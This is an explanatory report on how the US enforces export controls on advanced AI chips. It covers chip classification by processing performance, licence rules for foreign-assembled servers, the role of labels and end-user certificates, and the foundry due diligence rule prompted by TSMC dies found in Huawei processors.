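# Enforcing US export controls on AI chips through assembly location, labels and end-user certificates

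## How the controls classify AI chips and who needs a licence

The United States restricts foreign sales of its most powerful AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these restrictions as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods with both civilian and military uses. The restrictions mainly target China. BIS justified them in its first AI chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), by citing China's military-civil fusion strategy, under which civilian technology also serves the armed forces.

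The controls are harder to enforce because most AI chips don't leave a US factory through a US port. They come from factories in Taiwan, go into servers there or elsewhere in Asia, and change owner several times before anyone switches them on. US officials therefore rely on where companies assemble the hardware, what its labels and export papers show, and what the buyer certifies.

### The rules since October 2022

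BIS has rewritten the controls almost every year. The October 2022 rule created two export classification numbers (ECCNs), the codes that determine which controls apply to an item: 3A090 for AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. It covered chips based on both their computing power and the speed of their links to other chips, and Nvidia, the leading US designer, responded by making versions with slower links for Chinese buyers. A second rule, in force from 17 November 2023, dropped the link-speed test, added a test of computing power per unit of chip area and widened the list of countries, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export AI chips to any country, with exemptions for 18 allies and partners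 and for small orders, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and never did. In January 2026 BIS loosened its policy on exports to China of the Nvidia H200 and equivalent chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The latest change is an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has dealt with public comments. It has been in force since 19 November 2026, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, adds five countries to the licensing list, tightens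 the duties of chip factories and packaging plants, and extends the controls to data centres that serve Chinese customers.

### From the designer to the data centre

The Nvidia H100, which went on sale in 2022, is a useful example of how an AI chip reaches a buyer. Nvidia designs it in California but owns no chip factory, so it sends the design to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs). A packaging plant, or OSAT ("outsourced semiconductor assembly and test"), encloses the bare chip in its final package and tests it, though TSMC does much of this work itself for the H100. Contract manufacturers then mount the packaged chips on boards, commonly eight to a board, and a server assembler such as Super Micro or Dell builds the board into a server. A large buyer may buy the server directly from the assembler, while smaller buyers go through a distributor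 and often a reseller.

Contracts differ, but ownership and possession usually run as follows.

| Step | Who usually owns the goods | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | The designer owns the design; no chip exists yet | Nobody |
| Foundry | The foundry, until it delivers finished wafers to the designer | The foundry |
| Packaging plant | The designer | The packaging plant |
| Server assembler | The assembler if it has bought the chips; otherwise the designer or the customer who supplied them | The assembler |
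| Distributor | The distributor | Its warehouse, or a freight forwarder |
| Reseller | The reseller, sometimes for a few days | Often still the distributor or forwarder |
| Data centre | The operator, or a customer who rents space for its own machines | The operator |

A reseller can thus sign for servers that never enter its building, while the freight forwarder storing them knows little beyond what is in the papers. Responsibilities can also be divided at the data centre where the servers are installed. When BIS revised its authorisation scheme for data centres in January 2025, it had to allow for different parties owning the building, guarding it, owning the chips, running network security and using the computing power, as Mondaq notes.

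Whoever moves the goods is responsible for getting a licence, and the EAR distinguish three kinds of movement. An export is a shipment out of the United States. A re-export takes a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use inside one foreign country, as when one company in Kuala Lumpur sells a rack of servers to another. If an H100 travels from Taiwan to a server plant in Malaysia and then to a buyer in Thailand, both journeys can count as re-exports even though the chip never enters the United States. This is because the foreign direct product rule applies US controls to foreign-made goods produced with specified US technology or equipment. The de minimis rule also exempts a foreign-made product only if its controlled US content is below a set share. The Bureau of Industry and Security offered its more lenient review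 of H200 sales to China only for exports from the United States, and kept the presumption of denial for re-exports and in-country transfers.

### Classification and total processing performance

Whether moving an item requires a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 732*, the EAR's guide for exporters, arranges these questions as a series of steps with a flow chart.

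Classification comes first, and for AI chips it rests mainly on arithmetic. Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. The basic step in AI computing is to multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, and the rule counts that step as two operations. So

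TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length).

An H100 performs about 495 trillion such steps per second on 16-bit numbers, or 990 trillion operations, and 990 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The technical note to 3A090, which the customs broker GOMSA (2026) reprints, adds two rules. If a chip's TPP differs by bit length, the highest value counts. The H100's TPP is about the same at 8 bits, because the chip performs about twice as many operations on numbers half as long. The exporter must also use the chip's speed on dense matrices (tables of numbers), with no credit for skipping zeros. The rule therefore disregards the 16-bit speed Nvidia advertises for the H100, which is twice as high because it assumes such skipping.

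Since November 2023, paragraph 3A090.a has covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. The paragraph also covers any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92, where performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS added the density test to stop buyers from getting the same computing power from many smaller chips. If a designer cut the H100 into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is under 4,800. But the H100's area of 814 square millimetres would also be divided by four, so the density would stay at about 19.5 and 3A090.a would still cover each piece. Paragraph 3A090.b covers a band of weaker chips.

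Computers and circuit boards that contain 3A090 chips fall under 4A090. Some products already had a different ECCN because of another feature, such as encryption. BIS added ".z" paragraphs to nine existing codes so that the AI chip controls also cover these products. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, an exporter states a server's computing power on a licence application by adding up the TPP of its chips. Eight H100s have a combined TPP of about 127,000. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single recipient receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or roughly 1,700 H100s.

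None of this is visible on the outside of a chip, so in practice an exporter, freight forwarder or customs officer looks up its performance by model number. Exporters usually classify their own goods, though they can ask BIS for a ruling.

### Destination, end user and end use

Before 19 November 2026, AI chips needed a licence for about 40 countries, including China, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam, Egypt and Kazakhstan, by the count in Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Under the 2023 rule, BIS applied a presumption of denial to Macau and Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. It applied a presumption of approval to the others, unless the recipient belonged to a company from Macau or a D:5 country. The November 2026 rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there,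 as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Diversion means moving goods to a buyer or country other than the declared one without the required licence. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in these five countries if the exporter files reports. Law firms differ slightly on which countries were added. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved entities, while other firms count only the five. The Emirates were already on the 2023 list.

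A licence is required anywhere in the world if the recipient or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS introduced this test in 2023 to stop Chinese companies from buying through foreign subsidiaries. The AI Diffusion Rule then moved the provision to another section of the EAR, and after BIS promised not to enforce that rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS replied on 31 May 2026 that it did, wherever the subsidiary is, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). In the preamble to the November rule, BIS went further and maintained that the requirement had always covered a Chinese company that buys through someone else, even indirectly. It advised companies that had broken the requirement because they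 read it more narrowly to report themselves. Separately, nobody may send controlled US goods to organisations on BIS's Entity List without a licence.

An export can require a licence because of its end use alone. The 2022 rule applied this to supercomputers in China, and the November 2026 rule applies it to data centres anywhere that give companies from Macau or D:5 countries the use of more than 12 million TPP, which is about 750 H100s or 95 eight-chip servers.

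One such server leaving Taiwan needs no US licence if it goes to a Japanese bank for the bank's own work. If it goes to the Tokyo subsidiary of a Chinese company, it has needed a licence since November 2023, although the box, label and route may be the same as for the bank. For a Malaysian company in Kuala Lumpur, the licence requirement began on 19 November 2026.

### What a seller is supposed to know

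Sellers rarely see where their chips end up, and the end-use controls apply only where the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. The term is broader in the EAR than in ordinary speech. In a proposed rule of October 2004, the Bureau of Industry and Security quoted the definition then in force, which included an "awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will come about. Officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them. NYU Compliance & Enforcement explains that the high-probability standard has been in the EAR since 1996 and is aimed at wilful blindness. US anti-bribery law has used the same language since 1988 against companies that pay bribes through agents. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant broke the rules wilfully.

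People disagree about how little information is enough to count as knowledge. GW Thompson Law describes a case in which another company warned a firm named Unisol that its sale of cameras would be illegal, and BIS concluded from the warning that Unisol knew. The lawyer doubts that a tip-off is enough, particularly as the charging letter left open whether anyone at Unisol had read the warning. That doubt seems fair for a single unread message, but it is much weaker for a seller who has several warnings and asks no questions.

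A red flag is a circumstance that should make a seller stop and ask questions. Typical examples are a customer who will not say what the goods are for, a product that does not fit the customer's business, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. BIS added five for AI chips in 2023. Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre's failure to supply information about its customers is itself a red flag, which the exporter must resolve before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight interprets the provision more strictly, saying that BIS will presume the exporter knew if the data centre cannot or will not answer. On either reading, the seller is responsible for noticing the flag despite having a financial incentive to overlook it.

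### Declarations, inspections and the three supports

Exporters usually resolve a red flag by asking the buyer for an end-user statement, a signed declaration of who will use the goods, where and for what. The statement rests on the buyer's word and matters mainly in law, because a false one can be evidence of a crime and makes it harder for the buyer to claim a misunderstanding later. BIS also publishes a model certificate that suppliers can use to tell the next company in the chain whether an item falls under the foreign direct product rule, and in 2023 it confirmed that companies may use the form for all versions of that rule. Data centres now have to show exporters customer records, which are also private declarations.

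In an end-use check, US officials visit the place named in the papers and look for the goods. The check shows only where the goods were on the day of the visit. Officials need the host government's cooperation, which they do not always get. On the day of the first chip controls, BIS also announced that it could put a company on the Entity List if the company's government persistently prevented such checks. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) gives China as the example.

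Assembly location, labels and end-user certificates each provide a different kind of evidence for enforcement. Assembly location is hard to fake, and officials can visit the factory. It helps to determine which countries' rules apply to a server and who handles it, but not where the server goes next. Labels, which here include model numbers, serial numbers, and the description and ECCN on the export papers, connect a physical object to its legal status. There are a great many of them, and anyone with a printer can make a new one. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) that the items needing marking, analysis or other handling under the first rule ran into the tens of millions. Certificates cover the buyer's identity and intentions, which can't be learned from the factory or the label. Their reliability depends on the buyer's honesty and the seller's willingness to question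 it.

The inspector also depends on the labels. She confirms that the servers in a data centre are the ones the exporter shipped by comparing their serial numbers with those in the file.

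## A server assembled abroad: which US rules still apply

Suppose TSMC makes and packages eight H100s in Taiwan, a contract manufacturer builds them into a server in Penang, Malaysia, and a company in Bangkok buys the server. The goods never enter the United States, but they come under US export law if they are of US origin, contain too much controlled US content, or were produced with specified US technology. Meeting any of these tests gives BIS jurisdiction but does not by itself mean a licence is required. This distinction appears at the start of the EAR section on foreign-made goods, reproduced in its April 2022 form in PocketLaw's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*.

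A second version of the example, with the server plant in Guadalajara, Mexico, helps to show how much the place of assembly matters.

### US origin

The EAR apply to everything located in the United States and to US-origin items wherever they are. They don't define "US-origin" for goods, but in practice the term refers to where an item was made, regardless of who designed it. A chip made in Taiwan is therefore not US-origin even though Nvidia designed it in California, and assembling the server in Penang or Guadalajara doesn't make the server US-origin either.

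US rules would apply in two variations of this case. In the first, the chip is finished in the United States, so it stays under the EAR after it leaves. TSMC started making wafers for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Arizona in 2025. In the second, the server passes through the United States on its way between two foreign countries, which also brings it under the EAR. If the Guadalajara plant trucks its server to an airport in Texas for the flight to Bangkok, the server comes under US jurisdiction at the border. A server shipped from Penang is unlikely to pass through the United States.

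### The de minimis rule

A foreign-made product can also come under the EAR because of the US parts inside it. Section 734.4 sets the thresholds through a simple ratio:

controlled US content (%) = 100 × (value of controlled US-origin parts) ÷ (value of the finished product).

Under this test, the product is not subject to US rules if the result is 25% or less, or 10% or less for a few embargoed destinations such as Iran and Cuba. A part counts as controlled only if it would need a licence to go to the same destination by itself.

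The H100s are the expensive parts of the Penang server, but their value isn't counted as controlled content because they aren't of US origin. A US-made central processor or network card usually needs no licence for Thailand, so its value isn't counted either. The controlled content is therefore close to zero. If the server instead contained eight US-made AI chips at $25,000 each and sold for $300,000 (round figures, for illustration), the controlled content would be $200,000, or 67%. The assembler would have to sell the same server for at least $800,000 to bring that down to 25%. If the server went to a Japanese bank for its own work, however, the controlled content would be zero, because the chips need no licence for Japan.

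Moving the plant from Malaysia to Mexico affects this test only if it changes the price of the finished server. Since 19 November 2026, the thresholds have provided no exemption from the new control on data centres. Morrison Foerster describes this control as a "see-through" provision, under which a covered US-origin chip remains covered after it is built into a foreign product if somebody in the supply chain knows of the forbidden use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives the same interpretation.

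A product below the threshold can still be subject to US rules under the next test, which doesn't consider value.

### The foreign direct product rule

Section 734.9 contains several foreign direct product rules, each aimed at certain goods and certain destinations or buyers. The older rules cover military and space items, for instance, and others target Russia and companies on the Entity List. Under each rule, a product comes under the EAR if it was made with specified technology, software or equipment (the product scope) and is going to a specified place or person (the destination or end-user scope).

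Paragraph (h), the rule for advanced computing, covers goods that meet the description of 3A090 or 4A090, even if they carry another code. An item falls within its product scope if it is the direct product (the immediate result) of listed US technology or software, or if it is produced by a plant in which an essential piece of equipment is itself a direct product of such technology. PocketLaw's copy defines a "major component" of a plant as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment.

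An H100 falls under the rule by both routes. Its engineers used Nvidia's own US technology and circuit-design software from American companies, and TSMC's factory contains machines from American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. One essential American machine in the factory is enough for the rule to apply. A chip of this class would fall outside the rule only if the foundry used no American tools and the customer used no American design technology.

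The server needs its own analysis because the rule depends on which technology and equipment were used to produce the item being shipped. If the assembler follows a board or server design from Nvidia, Dell or Super Micro, the server is probably a direct product of US technology as well. A Malaysian firm using an entirely home-grown design could try to argue that assembling the server involves no listed US technology. But it would have to make the same argument about its design software, test equipment and purchased chip boards, and few manufacturers could.

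The advanced computing rule originally covered only goods bound for listed countries or for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. An H100 made in Taiwan and bound for an ordinary Malaysian buyer therefore became subject to the EAR only when someone set out to send it on to China. The January 2025 rule extended this scope worldwide, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule kept the worldwide scope but repealed most of the rest of the January 2025 rule.

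BIS's own account is less clear. The preamble to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) announces the end of the worldwide licence requirement and of "other regulatory changes" that the AI Diffusion Rule made, and its summary doesn't mention the foreign direct product rule. Morrison Foerster is still very likely right, because the new controls depend on the wider scope. BIS now claims authority over data centres "wherever located". If paragraph (h) still applied only to the old list of countries, the controls wouldn't cover a Taiwanese-made server in Japan, or most of the other hardware they were written for.

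### What moving the plant changes

| Question | Server built in Malaysia | Server built in Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Is it of US origin or in the United States? | No | No, unless it crosses US territory |
| Is more than 25% of its value controlled US content? | No, with chips made in Taiwan | No, with chips made in Taiwan |
| Does the foreign direct product rule apply? | Yes | Yes |
| Do the chips need a licence to enter the country? | Yes since 19 November 2026, unless an exception or exclusion applies | No, unless the recipient's headquarters or the end use requires one |
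| Does the server need a licence to go to a Thai company in Bangkok? | Yes since 19 November 2026 | Yes since 19 November 2026 |

A company can't avoid US jurisdiction by moving its assembly line, though the move can change the paperwork for incoming chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that goods already en route on the new rule's publication date could proceed under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

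A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) points out that the Malaysian requirement covers movements within the country as well as into it, so it still applies if a data centre in Johor, rather than the company in Bangkok, buys the Penang server. The exclusion for companies with US headquarters applies to the ultimate consignee (the last recipient named in the papers) or the end user. It therefore helps an American cloud company equipping its own data centre in Malaysia, but a Taiwanese manufacturer in Penang that builds servers for others needs another way to comply. The exclusion also comes with monthly reporting, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

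### Chips for manufacturing: License Exception ACM

A licence exception lets an exporter ship without applying for a licence if the shipment meets fixed conditions. License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) exists because AI chips have to cross several borders before they become a usable computer. BIS created it in January 2025 together with the AI Diffusion Rule, and it remained in effect after that rule ended. Morrison Foerster says that the November 2026 rule retains it, and Holland & Knight doesn't list it among the deleted exceptions.

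As BIS wrote it in January 2025, licence exception ACM allows a company to send AI chips, and computers containing them, to a private-sector recipient that will develop, produce or store such products. The recipient may not be in Macau or a D:5 country, or have its headquarters or ultimate parent company there. A firm controlled by a foreign government doesn't count as private-sector. The general limits on licence exceptions and the EAR's end-use controls still apply, so a supplier who knows that a supposed factory is a front for a Chinese data centre can't rely on ACM.

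In the example, ACM would cover shipments from Taiwan to the Penang plant. ACM mattered little for Malaysia while chips could go there without a licence, but since 19 November 2026 the plant's supply may depend on it.

ACM covers only manufacturing, which ends when the server is ready for use. Shipping the server to Bangkok is a new re-export, and the assembler can't reuse ACM because the Thai company will run the server and not build anything from it. The assembler needs a licence or a different exception. If the server first goes to another manufacturer, which installs it in a cabinet with cooling and network equipment, ACM could cover that step too. Even when a sale needs no licence, such as one to a Japanese buyer, the November rule requires the seller to notify the recipient that a licence becomes necessary if the server later gives restricted companies computing power above the threshold,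 according to Jones Day. The notice must also say that whoever makes that change has to obtain the licence.

ACM thus relies on the supplier's judgement about the factory. A supplier can check the factory itself quite well, since a server plant has an address, a production line and a customer list, but it's much harder to check that every server built there goes to an acceptable buyer.

### Why the chip keeps its status inside another product

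Each product normally has one export classification number, but a server can fit several descriptions. Nearly all servers encrypt data, for example, and encryption equipment has its own codes, 5A002 and 5A992, with fairly generous conditions for ordinary commercial goods. If only the encryption code mattered, a seller could put a restricted chip in an encrypting server and ship it under those conditions.

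An encrypting server with eight H100s is classified under the ".z" paragraph of its own code, as 5A002.z or 5A992.z, so the licence requirements for AI chips still apply to it. Crowell & Moring notes that the headquarters test of November 2023 also covered .z items. The data-centre control of November 2026 covers them too.

The first version of this repair loosened some existing controls. The codes that received .z paragraphs already carried older controls, imposed for reasons such as national security or missile technology, and those reasons determine which destinations need a licence. Sheppard Mullin's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) explains that BIS mistakenly replaced the older reasons with a single one, regional stability, for products containing an AI chip. The regional stability control applied to fewer countries than some of the controls it replaced. If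 a sensitive computer needed a national security licence for a certain country, its maker could in principle remove that requirement by adding a restricted chip. BIS restored the older controls from 4 April 2024 and split the .z paragraph of 3A001, the code for certain high-end electronic components, into four by reason for control.

Nobody seems to have shown that a company exploited the error. It lasted less than five months, and exporters would have had to notice it in a very long rule. But it shows how much depends on the codes, and how easily even the agency that writes them can get one wrong.

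### Four labels on one server

By the time the server leaves Penang, it and its papers carry at least four identifiers. Different parties assign these for different purposes, but people in the trade often treat one as evidence for another.

| Label | Who assigns it | Who checks it | Force under US export law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark of origin, such as "Made in Malaysia" | The manufacturer or importer, under the importing country's customs rules | Customs in the importing country | None of its own; it doesn't settle whether an item is subject to the EAR |
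| Tariff code | The importer, exporter or customs broker | Customs, mainly to set duties and keep statistics | It doesn't decide whether an AI chip needs a licence |
| ECCN | Usually the manufacturer or exporter; BIS gives a ruling if asked | BIS and US customs officers, and careful buyers and freight forwarders | It determines which controls apply |
| Serial number | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, for warranty and repair; officials during an end-use check | It sets no licence requirement but can prove which machine went where |

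The mark of origin is used for customs and typically identifies the country where the product last underwent a substantial change. Assembly in Penang may be enough to make the server Malaysian for that purpose. The mark does not record the use of American software or machine tools, so a server truthfully labelled "Made in Malaysia" can still be fully subject to US jurisdiction.

Tariff codes are broader than export classifications. Nearly all trading countries use the same first six digits, and heading 8471 covers data-processing machines from laptops to AI servers. A customs officer searching by tariff code will find the H100 server among a very large number of ordinary computers. BIS has based controls on tariff codes for many industrial goods bound for Russia, but it defines AI chips by performance. A false tariff code may still be an offence if it appears in an export declaration to US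 authorities.

The serial number is the only one of the four that identifies a particular machine. It helps an investigator most when the manufacturer records which chip went into which board and which board went into which server. Without those records, an investigator can learn little from the number on the case about what is inside.

A buyer may not know the technical facts that determine an item's ECCN, so BIS's model certificate can help. In the text that CustomsMobile reproduces, an authorised official of the supplier certifies that, to the best of the official's knowledge, the described items are subject to the EAR if certain future transactions take place. The certificate's reliability depends on the supplier's own analysis.

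### How an honest firm gets the code wrong

Suppose the Penang manufacturer has sold the same server for years under 5A992.c, the code for mass-market encryption products. A customer asks for a version with eight H100s. The engineers add a suffix to the model number, and the product database copies the old ECCN into the new entry. The sales department then sells the server to an ordinary company in Vietnam, where 5A992.c goods normally need no licence but AI servers have needed one for years. The invoice lists the H100s and names the real buyer. The firm has still broken the law, because it should have used a .z code. BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving that the firm knew about the violation, though a prompt confession usually reduces the penalty.

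A careful engineer can also misclassify a chip by using the wrong speed from its data sheet. The rule requires the highest TPP at any bit length. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists several speeds, including 67 trillion operations per second for ordinary 32-bit work. Multiplying that speed by 32 gives a TPP of 2,144, and dividing the TPP by the chip's area gives a performance density of 2.6. These figures are too low for 3A090.a, and even for 3A090.b, which covers weaker chips, so the H100 would appear to be uncontrolled. Its highest TPP comes from the circuits built for AI work and is about seven times as large.

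A server can also change after it is classified. A plant may correctly ship a chassis without AI chips under an ECCN with few restrictions, and a reseller in another country may then install the chips. The box and original invoice still show the old ECCN, so someone who relies on them for the next sale will unintentionally misclassify the server.

These errors make enforcement harder beyond the individual shipments, because investigators can't tell from a wrong code alone whether its author was careless or dishonest. They have to look for other evidence, such as emails, payments or a pattern of similar mistakes. Manufacturers could reduce the problem cheaply by publishing the ECCN for each exact configuration and setting their databases to require a new classification whenever an AI chip is added to a product.

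### Broad in law, thin in practice?

On paper, US jurisdiction over this hardware is very broad, and it continues after the first sale. Morrison Foerster points out that under the November 2026 rule, a company may need a licence to change how it uses a server it already holds, even if it had no part in the original transaction. In May 2025 BIS also declared that AI chips in 3A090 designed by Chinese companies are likely subject to the EAR wherever they are made. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) connects this to General Prohibition 10, which forbids people in any country to deal in an item they know is the subject of an export violation. A data centre operator in Bangkok that knowingly runs a smuggled server could therefore be breaking US law.

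A sceptic could object that these rules do not stop a shipment from leaving Malaysia. US electronic export filings cover shipments from the United States, so a server going from Malaysia to Thailand generates no such filing. BIS learns of the shipment if someone applies for a licence, files one of the new reports or informs on the seller. Malaysian officers at the airport enforce Malaysian law, which has its own requirements. If the exporter writes the wrong ECCN on the invoice, there may be no one along the route with both the duty and the knowledge to object. US authority over rented computing power is also open to challenge. WilmerHale observes that BIS used to say that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, and that BIS supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. This doubt does not affect the rules on physical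 servers.

The strongest argument that BIS can enforce its rules without an officer at the airport is that it has leverage over the plant's suppliers. A server manufacturer depends on a steady supply of chips from Nvidia, and losing that supply would cost it far more than it could earn from any one illegal sale. BIS can put the manufacturer on the Entity List. It can also press the host government, since under the November 2026 rule countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US control system. Rearranging the supply chain offers little protection. According to Sheppard Mullin, BIS said of its related controls on chipmaking that restructuring to avoid a licence requirement is a sign of attempted evasion.

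That reply is convincing for TSMC, Nvidia and a large assembler with a factory to lose. It is much less convincing for a reseller registered last month to buy forty servers, because the threat of losing future supplies means little to a company that never planned a second order. US control over foreign assembly is therefore real, and it is strongest at the factory, where the firms are few and all want more chips. It weakens with every resale, and by the second or third owner the authorities have little evidence besides the papers and the serial number.

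## Packaging plants and the presumption that a chip is restricted

Chips usually arrive at a server plant such as the one in Penang with an export classification that someone else chose. That classification first matters when the foundry ships the finished silicon. Until 2025, foundries largely accepted the customer's figures for how powerful a chip would be. BIS stopped relying on those figures after a Canadian laboratory found TSMC silicon inside Huawei's AI processors.

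### From Sophgo's order to Huawei's processor

In October 2024 TechInsights, a company that takes electronics apart to see who made the parts, found a TSMC die in an Ascend 910B, then Huawei's main AI processor. (A die is the bare piece of silicon that a packaging plant turns into a finished chip.) Huawei has been on the Entity List since May 2019, and TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. On 26 October Reuters reported that TSMC had stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines, because the die matched one Sophgo had ordered. Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei, so how the dies got into Huawei's processors remains disputed. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips made at 7 nanometres or finer.

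Estimates of the quantity differ. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that US officials had told the centre there were more than two million dies. That would be enough for about a million of Huawei's next processor, the 910C, which uses two dies. A month later Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND told Reuters he estimated nearly three million dies. Neither figure comes from published shipping records.

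TSMC knew the manufacturing process, the size of each die and the number of wafers, but it knew less about what the finished chip would do. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), contracts can forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's design file, and performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. Under guidance in force since late 2023, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips. TSMC could have applied the 50-billion test faithfully and found nothing wrong with the main die of Huawei's original Ascend 910. Huawei gave that die's area as 456 square millimetres, which is enough for about 41 billion transistors at roughly 91 million per square millimetre, a common estimate for TSMC's 7-nanometre process.

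Heim argued that the design was plainly meant for AI, and that TSMC should not have made it for a Chinese company when the risk of diversion to Huawei was so obvious. Sophgo sold AI chips of its own, so an AI design from the company was not unusual. But an order for millions of large dies was unusual for a designer of its size, and should have led TSMC to ask who was buying the finished product.

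### Which chips BIS presumes to be restricted

BIS responded with the foundry due diligence rule, which took effect on 16 January 2025 and required compliance from 31 January. Its preamble doesn't name Sophgo, but it describes two ways of deceiving a foundry. A designer can understate a chip's performance, or it can order a die just below the 50-billion mark and hire a packaging plant to build it into something more powerful. The rule therefore treats an advanced chip as restricted until a party that BIS trusts vouches for it.

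The presumption covers any logic chip (one that computes, as opposed to memory) made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors, which rise from the silicon surface. That includes many ordinary products, such as the main processor of almost any recent smartphone. The presumption binds only the foundry and the packaging plant. A distributor who later resells the chip classifies it in the usual way. The presumption also does not apply to finished computers under 4A090, so in practice it matters when a foundry hands silicon to a designer or a packaging plant.

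When such a chip is about to move, the foundry or plant must presume that it falls under 3A090.a and that its designer meant it for data centres. The designer's intent matters because the EAR restrict some powerful chips less if they are meant for other uses, such as gaming. Unless the company can rebut the presumption, it has to follow all the licence requirements for AI chips. It can do so with the designer's performance figures, if BIS accepts the designer, or with a transistor count from whoever packaged the chip.

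### Approved and authorised designers

An approved designer is a company that US officials have vetted and put on a published list. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, Boeing and the payments company Block. If an approved designer's data sheet gives a TPP and performance density outside 3A090.a, the foundry may rely on it. The ordinary licence rules still apply to an approved designer's 3A090.a chips, such as Nvidia's H100.

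An authorised designer has not gone through that vetting, but it must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in Group A:1 or A:5, two EAR lists made up mostly of US allies and members of export control agreements. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent may be located in Macau or a D:5 country. The designer must also agree to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. The foundry completes a form with 21 yes-or-no questions, and any unresolved "yes" is a red flag. Some questions are about whether the company really exists, such as whether it lacks a website or uses a telephone number from another country. Others are about whether its senior engineers also work for a restricted company, whether it is overpaying, and whether it has ordered more than a firm of its size should need. Every quarter the foundry reports the designer's name, the products and the quantities.

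A designer's status also matters later in the supply chain, because the Bureau of Industry and Security limited License Exception ACM, the exception for manufacturing, to 3A090.a chips from approved or authorised designers. A plant that uses Nvidia chips meets this condition, but one that builds servers around a chip from an unvetted start-up can't use ACM to bring that chip in.

### Counting transistors

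A designer without either status can still get an ordinary chip past the presumption through the company that packages it. This can be the foundry itself, if it does the work outside Macau and the D:5 countries, or an approved packaging plant. The January 2025 list had 24 approved packaging companies, among them ASE, Amkor, Samsung and TSMC. The packager attests to the "aggregated approximated transistor count" of the finished package:

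transistor count = sum, over all advanced logic dies in the package, of (transistors per mm² that the process allows × area of the die in mm²).

The formula leaves out memory dies and dies made with older processes. It also does not use the designer's transistor count, because the foundry knows the process and anyone with the die can measure its area.

If the result is below 30 billion, the presumption no longer applies, whether or not the package contains HBM. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for shipments "completed in 2027" and to 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. The text doesn't mention 2028, so read literally, the limit returns to 30 billion for that year, which BIS is very unlikely to have intended. People usually summarise the rule as 35 billion from 2027.

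Suppose a small firm that is neither approved nor authorised has TSMC make its 7-nanometre dies, with 91 million transistors per square millimetre, and has ASE package them. The results are as follows.

| Package | Estimated count | 2026 | 2027 | 2028, as written | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One die of 200 mm², with or without HBM | 18.2 billion | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| One die of 350 mm², no HBM | 31.9 billion | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
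| Two dies of 200 mm², no HBM | 36.4 billion | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Two dies of 200 mm², with HBM | 36.4 billion | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

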